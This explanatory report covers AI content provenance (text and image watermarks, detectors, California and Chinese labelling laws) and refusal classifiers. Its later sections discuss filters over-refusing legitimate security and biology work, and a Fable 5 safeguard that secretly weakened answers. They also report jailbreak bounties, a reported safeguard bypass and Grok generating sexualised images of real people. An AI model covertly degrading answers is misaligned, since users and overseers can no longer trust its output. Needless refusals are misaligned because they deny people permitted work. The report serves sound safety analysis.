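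Anthropic signed in July and announced in August that new Claude models would carry a text watermark worldwide. Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that users cannot turn it off. Anthropic explained the worldwide scope by saying that it didn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region" and would continue to evaluate other approaches. Users outside the EU got a safeguard that no EU rule required for them, mainly because Anthropic found it hard to exclude them. If Anthropic solves that problem, it could withdraw the watermark from those users.

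Before October, OpenAI had said only that it was working to extend its provenance measures to text. On 5 October it announced textGrain, a text watermark that is on by default only in the EU and opt-in for API customers, who build their own products on OpenAI's models. Rijo quotes the company as saying that the regional approach gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives, and only researchers and expert organisations it approves can use it.

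OpenAI published some test results, all at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and in about 95% of passages of 400 tokens. The detection rate was "substantially lower" for subjects that allow less choice of words, such as mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

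Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of about 300 words each, 100 of which came from ChatGPT. If students submit the ChatGPT essays unchanged, the detector catches about 95 of them and wrongly flags about 9 of the 900 honest essays. If students change a quarter of the words and detection falls to 17%, the detector catches 17 and still wrongly flags 9, so about one accusation in three would be false.

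Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that some schemes keep false positives to 1% only on average over all possible keys, while a company uses just one key, whose rate may be higher. If nine keys in ten never flagged human text and the tenth flagged 10% of it, the average would still be 1%, but a company with the tenth key would make ten times as many false accusations as it expected.

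The researchers rebuilt OpenAI's detector from its technical report and found an average close to 1%, with some keys well above it. The detector they tested for SynthID-Text sets its threshold using a sample of ordinary text, and when they gave it Python code instead, every key exceeded the target. Companies don't publish their exact settings, so the real detectors may behave differently.

For textGrain and similar schemes, Dao and colleagues recommend requiring stronger evidence before flagging a text, although this means missing more watermarked texts. They advise against using detectors like SynthID-Text's at all where a false accusation would do serious harm. In 2023, 69% of ChatGPT users expected false accusations, and their concern was reasonable.

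### The backlash and the argument about quality

Thousands of people argued online about Anthropic's announcement. Some said the watermark would make Claude's writing and code worse. Others said that it secretly identified users, that it was easy to remove, or that it was impossible to remove. Within a week, a tool advertised as removing it had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although no one had published evidence that the tool worked.

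In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, argued that a writing tool should not give up "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues about where a text came from. Gruber had taken "imperceptible" to mean that the words would stay the same, and guessed that Anthropic would use invisible characters.

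Two days before Gruber's article, Anthropic said the watermark never pushes Claude towards a word it would not otherwise have considered. It compared the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves seem just as random to the players, but someone who knows the digits can later work out how the game was played. Anthropic also said its internal tests had shown no effect on content, creativity or readability.

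The independent evidence mostly supports Anthropic on prose. Nemecek and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs of answers without telling it which one was watermarked. The judge usually called a tie, and overall the watermarked answers won 50.1% of the time on one model and 51.5% on the other. The watermark changed the text no more than rerunning the same prompt with a different random number did.

Results for code were more mixed. On Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of watermarked programs passed, compared with 63.8% of unmarked ones, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Programmers who said damage to their code was unavoidable were exaggerating, but their worry had some basis.

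None of these tests used Claude. Anthropic could settle the matter by releasing pairs of answers from the same Claude model, one with the watermark on and one with it off. Nemecek and colleagues think this would place little burden on the company.

It would be harder to settle whether the watermark identifies users. Anthropic says it does not, and the version of SynthID-Text that Google published contains no information about the user. But a company could give each customer a different key and check which key matches a text. Only an audit of the keys would show outsiders whether a company does this, and no body is accredited to carry one out.

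### Did users leave?

The announcement gave Anthropic's customers a chance to do what ChatGPT users had told OpenAI they would do. As the first section described, dozens of people posted that they had cancelled, but Anthropic said it had seen no broader trend. *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays more of Business Insider's interviews with four of these people. Some feared that the watermark would appear in their work for clients, including programming projects. One subscriber was moving to Cursor and Grok, although Grok's developer faces the same Article 50 duty in the EU.

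Dozens of cancellations are few for a company that had 300,000 business customers alone by September 2025. Anthropic would have struggled to say that it saw no trend if close to 30% of users had sharply cut back. But it made that statement within days of the announcement and was referring to cancellations, which would not include a subscriber who sends Claude half as many questions or waits for an annual plan to run out.

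OpenAI's survey had also asked about different conditions, in which a rival had no watermarks. By August 2026 the major providers had all signed the same code, so someone who left Claude over the watermark could expect to meet another one fairly soon, at least in Europe. If few users left, that could mean either that the survey exaggerated their dislike of watermarks or that the law removed their reason to switch. Anthropic hasn't published the usage figures that might show which explanation is right.

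OpenAI is in a better position to find out. Its watermark is on by default in the EU and off elsewhere, so it can compare changes in ChatGPT use inside and outside the EU. It can also measure demand for the watermark directly by counting how many API customers choose to turn it on. Publishing either result would be more useful to legislators than another survey.

### Where the companies stood at the December deadline

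By early November, Anthropic had extended marking well beyond its newest models. Of the 18 models on its list, 14 supported all three kinds of marking: text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, text watermarks through cloud partners, and content credentials on files. Anthropic was still completing the rollout of three of these 14 models on Amazon's cloud. The other four models, all older, supported only one kind of marking. Anthropic also warned that Sonnet 4.6 might not mark text reliably if a customer changed certain settings.

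In October, OpenAI promised to reach eligible EU users "over the coming weeks", and in November Dao and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was rolling out textGrain to Codex. The companies' last published positions before the deadline were as follows.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| First marked text | 2024 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
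| On by default | Gemini consumer products | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU |
| Who can check text | No public tool for Gemini's text | Eligible organisations and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Detection was the weakest part. On the day of the deadline, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...* that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service. In November the service was still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations.

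Companies have respectable reasons for keeping a detector private. Anyone with unlimited access could edit a text until the tool stopped flagging it, and a careless teacher could treat a false positive as proof. But restricting the detector also helps companies commercially, because users object more to being found out than to the watermark itself. A company that marks every answer but lets few people check for the mark spares its customers most of what they would object to. The public then gets less of the benefit that it supported by four to one in 2023.

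## Marks on AI-generated images, audio and video

Companies began marking AI-generated images long before text. Google has watermarked its AI-generated images since 2023, and OpenAI began attaching content credentials to its images in February 2024, more than two years before it announced a text watermark. Both had signed the White House pledge on audio and visual content, but no law required either company to mark anything at the time.

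### Three kinds of mark and how each one fails

A *visible label* is a logo, icon or caption in the picture itself, so anyone can crop it out or paint over it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) write in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that ordinary viewers may not understand what a visible mark means. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's law on marking, argues in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) that labels can also mislead people by implying that unlabelled content is authentic.

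A content credential can record which tool made a picture, when, and how someone edited it. Its signature lets software detect changes to the record but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it along with the file's other metadata. Social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, and a screenshot doesn't copy it.

A watermark changes the pixels or the sound. In one simple method, software hides a pattern in the last binary digit of the numbers that represent the colour of chosen pixels. These numbers usually run from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference between 200 and 201. Compressing the picture can erase the pattern, because compression discards small differences. Sturdier methods put the pattern into the frequencies that compression uses, or into the random noise from which an image model starts, but they need more computing.

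Editing can still defeat a modern watermark. In July 2026, Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image model, and Meta's detector recognised all of them. When Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 55% of them, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*. With only 40 pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal. But people often crop pictures before posting them, without meaning to hide anything.

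Watermarks can also end up on real pictures. According to the California committee's analysis, someone can run a genuine photograph through an AI system, get it back unchanged except for the watermark, and post it as apparent proof that a real event was faked.

OpenAI now puts both a credential and a watermark on its images, because the credential carries more detail and the watermark survives more handling. If its checking tool finds neither, that result doesn't rule out OpenAI as the source.

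### Why pictures came before prose

OpenAI had doubts about marking images too. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, the company said that metadata was of limited use until more browsers and platforms adopted it, and that motivated people could evade watermarks relatively easily. It still attached credentials to DALL·E 3 images. OpenAI gave easy evasion as one of its main reasons for holding back its text watermark, but that objection applied at least as strongly to credentials, so something else probably explains why it marked images and not text.

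One difference is that a watermark affects an image less than it affects text. A square image 1,024 pixels wide contains more than three million colour values, and software can adjust many of them without anyone noticing. A 200-token answer offers at most 200 choices of word. Credentials don't change the picture at all, and OpenAI described the effect of adding them as "negligible", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI is adding new watermarks to DALL-E 3*.

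Images also had a shared standard, C2PA. Camera makers, news organisations and software companies had already developed it, so OpenAI could adopt a format other companies' tools could read. In June 2026, the California committee still found it "far less clear" how to watermark text than images or video.

Scandals added to the pressure on companies to mark AI-generated media. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. In Hong Kong, a company lost $25.6 million after scammers staged a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had put audiovisual marking first because people widely considered such content riskier than text.

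Finally, people who make pictures with AI probably have less to fear from being found out. Students and office workers often present a chatbot's text as their own, while many people share AI pictures as jokes or illustrations. This is the hardest of the four explanations to check. OpenAI's 2023 survey asked ChatGPT users about detecting text, and their answers may not apply to designers who sell AI images to clients. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that image companies, too, often want to let customers create content that shows no sign of its origin.

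### A test of 50 image generators

Google and OpenAI are unusually large and closely watched. Before the EU's marking duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators to see what the wider market was doing.

The researchers divided the market into four groups. For the first, they searched Google for "AI image generation" and picked ten companies that ran their own models and let people in Europe try them for free. The same search on Google and in Apple's App Store produced 30 more websites and apps. Half of these named the outside models they used, and the other half presented the technology under their own brand. The last ten were five of the most downloaded image models and five trending image apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

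The researchers made at least two pictures with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. They also read each company's documentation and any public code, inspected the metadata, checked for C2PA credentials and ran the two watermark detectors they could find.

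The study found a machine-readable mark in 19 of 50 systems, or 38%. Only four systems, or 8%, put a visible label on deepfakes by default. Another five added one only for non-paying users or let users choose whether to add one, which brings the total to 18%.

| Type of provider | Systems | Machine-readable mark | Found in only some images | Visible label by default | Visible label optional or free version only |
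|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Names the outside model it uses | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses its own brand only | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The 38% figure is a high estimate because the researchers found a watermark in only some pictures from five of the 19 systems. Without them, the share falls to 28%. The marks were also often weak. Twelve systems used metadata, including five with C2PA credentials, and only eight had a watermark in the pixels.

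The results may also be too low. The researchers could have missed watermarks that had no public detector, and where a system had no download button, their way of saving the picture may have stripped its metadata. The 38% figure is also the share of systems, not of pictures. ChatGPT and Gemini both marked their images, but each counts the same in the survey as a little-known phone app.

Of the companies that ran their own model, 80% marked their images, close to the 84% that Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories with audio or visual models. Only 28% of the other 40 systems did so. A legislator who looked only at the best-known companies would have concluded that voluntary marking was working well.

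Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the large companies had their own reasons to mark AI-generated pictures. Many run a search engine or social network that they don't want to fill with unidentified AI pictures, and models can get worse when companies train them on AI output. In the earlier inequality, B is larger for these companies. This explanation fits Google, Microsoft and X, but it can't be complete, because Midjourney, Ideogram and Runway also marked their pictures and don't own a major platform.

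Many of the small app makers used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which both publish watermarking code, but the researchers found no watermark in many of these apps' images. They recommend building the watermark into the model itself, so that app makers would have to work to remove it rather than to add it.

### Visible labels and the price of removing them

Companies that run their own models could easily have added a logo to each picture, but only two of the ten had a visible mark, while eight had a hidden one. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute this to the effect on users rather than to cost or technical difficulty. Some of the ten refused to make the picture of Trump, which addresses the same danger without labelling other users' pictures.

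Some smaller companies charged customers to remove the label. StableDiffusionWeb, Monet and WOMBO Dream put a visible mark only on pictures from their free versions, and two other apps let users decide whether to include one. Charging for removal brings in revenue only because people dislike the label. A label that can be removed this way is nearly useless as a safeguard, since anyone planning a deception can buy a subscription. The researchers think this practice is unlikely to satisfy the EU AI Act.

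OpenAI also leaves the choice to users. Its help page tells them to ask for a visible watermark in the prompt if they want one. OODA Loop reported in 2024 that DALL·E 3 images would carry a visible "CR" symbol in the top left corner, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found only the hidden credential in ChatGPT's pictures. Either OpenAI dropped the symbol or the report was wrong. In August 2026, Google also decided to let users remove its visible watermarks.

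### What California and China require

California's governor signed SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, in September 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) applied to AI generators with more than a million monthly users that were accessible in the state. It set three main duties for images, video and audio, and did not require marks on text:

1. *A hidden mark.* It has to convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It also has to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible.
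2. *A free public detector.* Users must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and developers must be able to call the tool from their own software. The provider can't keep uploaded files longer than compliance requires.
3. *The option of a visible label.* The provider had to offer one, but users decided whether to include it.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a missing detector counts as one violation a day, a year without one would cost about $1.8 million, which is serious for a small app maker but trivial for Google. A court might count violations differently, but on this reading P, the expected penalty, is far smaller than under the EU's Article 50.

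Two months after the law took effect, California amended it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the amending bill, SB 1000, which the state enacted on 30 September with immediate effect. The bill removed the one-million-user threshold, so the law now covers the small generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues found were least likely to mark their images. It also removed the option of a visible mark.

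TechNet, a technology trade group, had called visible labelling requirements "unfeasible". That is hard to accept for an ordinary logo, which several companies already used, but more reasonable for SB 942, which required that the visible label also be extraordinarily difficult to remove. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected to the change, arguing that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where a picture came from.

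China, by contrast, has required both visible and hidden labels on synthetic content since 1 September 2025, under rules that four government bodies issued jointly, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). The rules cover text as well as images, audio, video and virtual scenes. When a service lets users download or copy its output, the file must contain the visible label, according to a translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This requirement matters because a label that disappears on download doesn't protect people who see the file outside the app, as the free-version labels in the 50-system survey show.

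The Chinese rules also require app stores to ask developers whether they offer generative AI and to check their labelling materials, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains. A national standard sets the format of the labels.

| | California, from 2 August 2026 | California, since 30 September 2026 | China, since 1 September 2025 |
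|---|---|---|---|
| Generators covered | More than a million monthly users | Any that the public can use in the state | Online services that generate synthetic content |
| Covers text | No | No | Yes |
| Visible label | Provider must offer it | Not required | Required |
| Hidden mark | Required, and hard to remove | Required, and hard to remove or tamper with | Required in the file's metadata |

China's hidden label is weak because it is stored in metadata, which is easy to strip. To compensate, the rules forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China further regulates AI-generated content*, 2025). The ban may deter companies from selling label removers, but it doesn't help when a file loses its metadata by accident.

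Fake recordings of Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, angered people in China. In them, he appeared to complain about traffic and hurl insults. The recordings had drawn more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

### Was OpenAI's 2026 upgrade voluntary?

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and released a preview of a public checking tool. OpenAI announced both in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On 31 July, it added watermarks to audio, extended the tool to audio files and let developers call the tool from their own software. California's law and Article 50 both took effect on 2 August.

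The upgrade closely matches the text of SB 942:

| Duty in SB 942 | What OpenAI had before May 2026 | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark that is hard to remove | Credentials on images, which are easy to strip | SynthID on images in May and on audio in July |
| Free public detector | An image classifier in a 2024 research preview | A public tool for images in May and for audio in July |
| Access to the detector for developers' software | No such access to the public tool, which did not exist | Access from 31 July |

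The timing of OpenAI's first public checking tool also suggests that the law prompted its release. SB 942 was due to start on 1 January 2026, but in October 2025 the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start to 2 August. OpenAI released the tool between those dates. It could have done so in January if it had wanted to offer the tool regardless of the law, but the tool may not have been ready, or the agreement with Google may have taken time.

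OpenAI's earlier record suggests that the law wasn't its only reason for marking images. It had attached credentials to images since February 2024, seven months before California passed SB 942. It had also used visible watermarks in its video generator, Sora, and an audio watermark in its voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine. The May announcement didn't mention a legal duty, though companies have an obvious reason to present compliance as voluntary. The stronger evidence is that the announcement set no regional limit on the image watermark, whereas OpenAI later turned its text watermark on by default only in the EU. If OpenAI had seen image marks purely as a legal burden, it might have confined them to California and Europe.

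The law therefore probably determined when OpenAI released the public detector and the stronger watermark. Without the law, OpenAI would probably have kept some kind of hidden mark on its images, but perhaps only the kind that a screenshot removes.

Other companies followed a similar timetable. Meta and TikTok both released public detectors in the summer of 2026, EBU Spotlight reported. Google had begun opening its detector to everyone in late 2025. Google said in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) that it was working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI to spread SynthID. A shared watermark also lowers R, the profit each company would lose to rivals that don't mark their content.

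### Compliance after 2 August

The law led to several new detectors, but many companies still had none after it took effect. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a check of 13 companies that appeared to exceed California's user threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and the music generator Suno. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran the check with the human rights group WITNESS.

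The researchers could find no dedicated public detector for seven of the 13 companies, an apparent breach of the law. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised every test picture made by its own generator. Some of the companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the Californian and European laws took effect, which is better evidence for the effect of a mandate than OpenAI's mixed record.

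A company may mark its pictures without offering a detector, but then the public can't easily check for the mark unless it follows an open standard that another tool can read. SB 1000 has since allowed companies to direct users to a compatible third-party tool, so some of the gaps that Indicator found in August may have become legal in September without the company building anything.

A working detector can also leave out part of what the law covers. EBU Spotlight reported that OpenAI's tool accepted images and audio but couldn't check videos made with OpenAI's products, so journalists tried uploading screenshots from videos instead.

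California will next regulate large online platforms, where marks tend to disappear. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must let users inspect the origin information attached to AI-generated content, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. Qualifying cameras and other recording devices must start adding such information to real pictures in 2028. Until then, someone who finds a suspicious picture usually has to guess which company made it, and checking it depends on that company having a detector and on nobody having cropped the picture too far.

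## Refusals and the filters behind them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ship chatbots that refuse some requests by default, although no law in the United States or Europe specifically required this when they began. Refusals are the hardest case for the view that companies avoid safeguards whose drawbacks users notice. A user who is refused notices immediately, knows which company is responsible and can put the same request to a rival, so R in the earlier inequality should be large.

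### How a chatbot comes to refuse

The model writes some refusals itself, because its developers train it to decline dangerous requests. Others come from *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block a response regardless of what the main model would have written. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both as layers of a wider defence, which also includes looking for patterns of misuse afterwards.

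Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic trains filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to restrict. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is not.
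2. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating and rewording them.
4. The developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers, adding harmless examples to reduce mistakes.
5. When someone uses the chatbot, the first classifier checks the request. The second reassesses the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

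*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request. It happens partly because harmless and harmful requests can look alike, and a filter usually has access only to the words of the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen they want to protect against.

Companies also over-refuse on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

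### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it refuses. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,999,000 are harmless, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
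|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 1,000 | 51% |

If the filter mistakenly refuses 0.1% of harmless requests, it refuses more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. But someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get a mistaken refusal only about once every 50 days, which is unlikely to make many people switch to another chatbot.

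But the mistakes don't affect everyone equally. If the filter has a false positive rate of 0.1% and all its mistakes fall on the 1% of requests that concern biology or computer security, it wrongly refuses about one in ten of those. A virologist could find the chatbot useless even though the company reported the 0.1% rate truthfully. R then depends mostly on how much the company earns from virologists and security testers.

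### What Anthropic's filters cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a version of their classifiers that put security ahead of convenience and refused much more often than later versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to break the early version and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave.

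The second version was more practical. It refused more than 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Some of the extra refusals were correct, but if harmful requests are as rare as in the example, most were probably mistakes.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, say that these drawbacks made the 2025 system less practical to deploy. Their replacement screens all traffic with a check that uses little compute, then sends anything suspicious to a more compute-intensive classifier, which decides whether to block it. The first check can raise false alarms fairly often, because each one uses only a little extra compute and doesn't cause a refusal. In one version, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.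 In the final version, the first check reuses calculations that the main model has already made, so it adds almost no compute.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 refusals per million requests, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate. It used one-fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which had used about 50% more than the previous generation. Combined with the 2025 figure of 23.7%, this suggests that the filters now add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

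Anthropic measured all of this itself, on traffic that outsiders can't examine. If its figures are right, research greatly reduced C, the direct cost, and the annoyance that contributes to R. The case for shipping these filters voluntarily became much stronger within a year, with no change in the law.

### OpenAI's partial answers

With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced another way to make safety less annoying. Earlier models were trained to comply or refuse based on the request, which works badly for *dual-use* questions, whose answers have both innocent and dangerous uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models on the safety of their answers instead. The training penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, which can include suggesting a safer alternative.

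If someone asks how a common pesticide poisons people, a model trained either to comply or to refuse might decline altogether. A model with the newer training could describe the symptoms and first aid but leave out anything that would help a poisoner. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 on dual-use questions and much more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe.

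*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adding an explanation and a constructive alternative to refusals, and reports that other researchers have also been moving beyond bare refusals.

Partial answers make commercial sense because a user who gets one has less reason to leave than a user who gets nothing. But they are harder for outsiders to check than refusals, which anyone can count, because it takes an expert to judge whether a partial answer left out the right details.

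### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic used a different compromise when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. The same happened if the request looked like part of an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations.

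Anthropic said it had tuned the filters to block too much, and it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of all sessions involved a switch. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the constitutional classifiers, because a session can contain many requests and counts if even one is flagged.

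The complaints came largely from specialists, whose block rates such averages don't show. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief had seen the filters block legitimate prompts far more than 5% of the time, including prompts that used basic defensive-security terms. it-daily reported that Fable 5 had refused to scan source code for unused lines without first switching to Opus. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the filters also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, which refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

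When a request concerned the development of cutting-edge AI models, a safeguard in Fable 5 deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible.

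Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be more robust. The company said a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. That may be true, but hiding refusals made their drawbacks less noticeable only until people learned about the practice, and users who can't tell which answers have been weakened have reason to doubt all of them.

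Government pressure then made the filters stricter. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

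Anthropic said that weaker models could also find the software flaws that the report said Fable 5 had found, so by its own account the new classifier prevented little additional harm. No law specifically required the classifier, but it would be a stretch to call it fully voluntary, because the government's order had led Anthropic to withdraw its best public model.

### Which refusals companies relax

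In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to allow more harmless uses. In its tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could get more help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, even when legitimate researchers sent them.

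Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but improvements to the filters meant fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November model kept strong safeguards in both cybersecurity and biology. For its Opus models, Anthropic also considers how trustworthy an account appears, to avoid blocking legitimate requests.

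OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed refusals where a mistake would do limited harm. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to weigh how severe the harm could be, while Anthropic allowed questions about symptoms but kept blocking those about virology. Bad advice about symptoms usually harms one person at a time, and it may be hard to trace to a chatbot. A single failure that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill many people and ruin the company.

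It's harder to show that companies relax refusals because their rivals are more permissive. They have an incentive to, since a security tester whose work keeps getting blocked can switch to another model, and the competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows for this. But Anthropic attributed its August change to a better classifier and didn't mention competitors. That change mostly removed mistakes, so it is weak evidence that competition makes companies accept more danger.

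A company's strongest reason to ship unpopular filters may be that they let it sell the product at all. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Broad filters annoyed biologists but let the company start earning money from programmers and office workers straight away. In the inequality, the revenue from those weeks adds to B, the private benefit. This reasoning applies only if the company has already decided not to release the model without safeguards.

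### Grok's sexualised images of real people

xAI, the developer of Grok, made a different choice about images. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could give Grok a photo of a real person and have it undress them or put them in a sexualised pose. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse that resulted at 23,000 or more. The scandal was easy to foresee, so the fear of one doesn't guarantee that a company will build a filter.

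French ministers referred Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January. The same day, a statement from Grok acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" that had led to images of minors in minimal clothing, according to ARY News' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). By 5 January, the British media regulator Ofcom had contacted X and xAI to ask how they were protecting users. Britain's data protection regulator also demanded information, and the European Commission told X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.

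xAI's first restriction, at the end of that week, was to limit the image tool to paying subscribers. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer said this was "not a solution", as Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* reported. The restriction resembled the image apps that charge customers to remove a visible label, because anyone willing to pay could carry on. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

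By 15 January, X had announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This time the restriction also applied to paying subscribers, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. But Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports that the restriction covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok Assistant on X. People in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear that morning. California began an investigation at about the same time, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January, according to The Herald (2026).

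xAI said it was blocking such images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal" but didn't list them, according to The Star's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). As with OpenAI's text watermark, the geography is revealing. A company that wanted to spare people this treatment for their own sake would have had no reason to stop at a border. Public anger was growing over the same two weeks and probably also played a part, but it doesn't explain the regional limit.

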